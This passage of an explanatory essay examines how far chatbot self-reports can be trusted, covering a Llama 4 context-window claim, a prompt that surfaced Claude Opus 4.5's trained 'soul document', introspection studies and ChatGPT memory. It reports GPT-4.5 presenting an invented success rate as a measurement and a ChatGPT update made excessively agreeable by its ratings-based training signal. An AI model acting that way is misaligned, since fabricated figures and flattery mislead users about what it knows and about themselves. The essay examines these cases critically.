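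Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models put too much weight on recent performance when predicting stock returns, and that their predictions were too optimistic compared with later returns. If the same happens with cryptocurrencies, ChatGPT may have been a "big fan" of Bitcoin partly because its training data ended in 2021, a boom year.

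In Notariya's test of Grogan's prompt, ChatGPT answered that Bitcoin was unlikely to reach $100,000 before 2030. It had passed that price by January 2025, when the 430 bitcoin that Grogan linked to Ross Ulbricht were worth about $109,000 each. A single missed forecast doesn't show that the odds were bad.

Nobody can yet score the 2035 odds. A coin could collapse early, but its survival can't be confirmed until 2035. Even then, the four coins will provide less evidence than four independent tests would, because cryptocurrency prices tend to rise and fall together. The claim about aliens may never be scored, because only the imaginary judge in the prompt could settle it.

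## Later posts to 2025: what chatbots say about themselves and their users

The press paid much less attention to Grogan's later chatbot posts than to his two threads of 2023. Other records can help to check one of the later posts, from about April 6, 2025. In it, Grogan wrote that Llama 4, a family of language models from Facebook's owner, Meta, seemed to be live on Meta's website, "else its hallucinating something very specific". The specific detail was a context window of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 7.5 million words of English.

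Grogan relied on a self-report, meaning a model's statement about itself, its instructions, its version or its inner states. He argued that a chatbot would be unlikely to make up such an unusual detail.

### The Llama 4 post

Grogan was right about the website. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5 and invited people to try its chatbot, Meta AI, "built with Llama 4", on the web. His uncertainty was reasonable, because April 5 was a Saturday. Interconnects' *Llama 4* calls the Saturday release "utterly bizarre" for such a prominent product and says most people had expected it at a Meta conference later in the month.

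The 10 million tokens also match a published figure. The release statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives Scout a window of "10M+" tokens, and Meta's product page, *Llama 4*, gives 10 million. But Maverick's window is only 1 million tokens, according to a summary on the forum Hacker News, *General overview below, as the pages don't seem to be working well*. Meta didn't specify in its invitation which model ran the chatbot. If it was Maverick, the answer was true of the Llama 4 family but ten times too high for the model that gave it. A company can also set a lower limit in its own product, so even a chatbot running Scout might not have accepted 10 million tokens.

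It isn't clear where the chatbot got the number. A model can't directly read the size of its context window. Llama 4's training cutoff was August 2024, more than seven months before the release, so its main training data couldn't have included the announcement. Meta could have put the figure in the chatbot's hidden instructions or taught it to the model in later training. The chatbot could also have found the figure in a web search, because Meta had published it by April 5.

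Grogan's argument would be much weaker if the chatbot could search the web. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot running Llama 4 gives the 10 million figure in 60 percent of chats, while one running an older model makes it up in 1 percent. Seeing the figure then multiplies the odds in favor of Llama 4 by 60. But if the older model can search the web and finds the figure in 30 percent of chats, seeing it only doubles the odds. Grogan considered that the answer might be true or hallucinated (made up), but a chatbot running an older model could also have repeated a true fact about Llama 4. The answer would have been much better evidence a week before the announcement.

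Even a correct model name can leave doubt about which version is running. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that the leaderboard score Meta advertised for Maverick came from an "experimental chat" version. A correct context window size doesn't show how well a model uses the text it takes in, because finding one sentence in a million words is much easier than comparing arguments spread across all of them. The Decoder pointed out that Meta hadn't addressed how Scout handled long texts beyond simple text matching.

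### Hidden text from Claude Opus 4.5

A longer self-report can provide more evidence. In *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025), Richard Weiss describes asking Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, for its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The model's answer included a long section on the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have. Weiss regenerated the answer ten times and got nearly the same wording each time.

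Such near-identical copies suggest that the model had either memorised the text or received it as input. If a model were making up a 1,000-word passage and had a 99 percent chance of repeating its earlier choice at each word, it would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 23,000 tries (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). Repeating "10 million" ten times would be much weaker evidence, since a model can easily repeat a short guess. The argument also requires some randomness in the answers, which Röttger and colleagues had turned off in their political tests.

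Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She added that the versions people extracted weren't always completely accurate. So Opus 4.5 was largely right about the content, but it mistakenly presented text learned in training as part of its current instructions, and ten more regenerations wouldn't have exposed that mistake.

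### Explanations of odd behavior

Models also make claims about their own training. In *On GPT-4.5* (Mowshowitz, 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4.5 whether a prompt could use "Dr. Elara Voss", a name that language models often give to characters in stories, as an example of bland writing to avoid. GPT-4.5 said yes, called the name one of OpenAI's "canonical" examples, and put the method's success rate at about 70 to 85 percent.

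The conversation Mowshowitz published contains no trials from which GPT-4.5 could have calculated a success rate, and he hadn't asked for one. Like the odds in Grogan's betting-market prompt, the figure looks like a measurement. Mowshowitz added GPT-4.5's suggested text to his custom instructions, which ChatGPT includes in the model's input in every chat, and planned to see how much changed. Comparing writing with and without the instruction is a better test than asking the model whether it works.

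GPT-4.5 also uses the word "explicitly" oddly often in that conversation, three times in two short replies, including twice in one sentence. A user on OpenAI's forum complained of the same habit in *Bug in GPT 4.5, it adds the words explicit & explicitly*, and put the frequency at almost twice a paragraph. Two sightings are still anecdotal, but the claim is easy to test without relying on what GPT-4.5 says about itself, by counting the word in a few hundred answers and comparing the total with another model's.

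Finding the cause of a habit is harder. OpenAI traced a different habit, frequent mentions of goblins and similar creatures, to its own training. Andy Berman, a software executive quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*, said OpenAI had "rewarded creature metaphors while training one personality", meaning a conversational style that users can select. The habit then spread to the other personalities. OpenAI explained that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere, especially when developers reuse the model's answers as training material.

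As part of its fix, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins. Developers found that instruction in the code, which is better evidence than a chatbot's description of its instructions. But the evidence of the cause was in OpenAI's training records. If asked why it kept mentioning goblins, a model could have given a plausible reason without access to those records. The "explicitly" habit may have a similar cause, but the goblin case doesn't establish that.

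### Experiments on self-reports

Researchers can get around the lack of records by creating the state they ask a model to report. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because Lindsey had chosen the concept, he knew the right answer.

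Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the experiment, noticed and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable settings. It hardly ever claimed to notice anything when Lindsey had injected nothing, so lucky guessing probably doesn't explain the successes. But it still failed in about 80 percent of trials at those settings, so such self-reports aren't much use for finding out what a model is doing. Noticing an injected pattern is also a different ability from knowing one's version number or context window, which a model would have to learn from text.

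In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn by watching it. They trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behavior from the same data. The first model's predictions were still more accurate. This advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing.

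### Chatbot memory

No post by Grogan about chatbot memory can be traced to a dated source. Memory is still relevant to posts like his because it can change what a chatbot says about itself or its user, and a screenshot may not show this.

ChatGPT uses two kinds of memory. During a chat, it can save short notes, such as a user's job or preferred writing style, which the user can read and delete. Since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on earlier chats, partly through summaries that the software prepares. In a new chat, the software adds notes and summaries to the model's input along with the user's message. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers. The model processes the notes like any other text, so it can often repeat them accurately.

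Anthropic relies on this ability in a feature for users who switch to Claude from another chatbot. Willison (2026) explains that the feature is a prompt the user pastes into the old chatbot to get a list of everything it has stored about them. The prompt ends by asking the chatbot to confirm that the list is complete. The chatbot's answer to this is less reliable than the list itself, because the model can only compare the list with the notes in its input, so it can't detect any that the software left out.

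A model is also poorly placed to diagnose a fault in its own memory. In *Memory/Context Corruption & Contradiction in ChatGPT (GPT-4.5)*, a user posted a bug report that GPT-4.5 had written, supposedly on its own initiative. The report describes notes from one chat appearing in another and a chat title being overwritten, both of which the user could check. It also cites "the assistant itself" as describing a serious fault in the infrastructure, but this adds no evidence because the assistant was GPT-4.5.

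Memory can make a chatbot's general remarks seem personal. In October 2024, many people tried a prompt from Tom Morgan that asked ChatGPT to tell them something they might not know about themselves. Willison called the results a "thinly disguised horoscope". ChatGPT couldn't yet refer to whole past conversations, so an insight that seemed to draw on months of chats could have rested on a few saved notes. People often accept flattering statements that fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Researchers could test for this by showing users their own insight beside a stranger's, without labels. If users picked their own only about half the time, the insights would contain little that was personal.

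A later prompt, which Willison credits to Wyatt Walls, asks ChatGPT to print the summaries themselves. Its output is more useful for checking because users can compare each statement with their old chats.

Flattery can also come from a model's training. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It blamed a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Willison (2025) had suspected memory, and he took OpenAI's explanation to mean that memory may have contributed but was not definitely the cause. A user who asks for an insight may therefore get flattery from the training and personal details from the notes, and can easily mistake the combination for understanding.

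*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives a better picture of what the notes contain, based on 2,050 saved notes from 80 ChatGPT users who donated their data, about 26 each. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the notes without the user asking it to. About 28 percent contained personal data as defined by European privacy law, and 52 percent contained psychological information about the user, so ChatGPT often had real material for a personal remark. What the user had written directly supported 84 percent of the notes. The other 16 percent, about 330 notes, had weaker support, and ChatGPT could repeat any errors in them in later chats. People who donate their data may differ from other users, for example by having less sensitive conversations, so these percentages may not hold for ChatGPT users in general.
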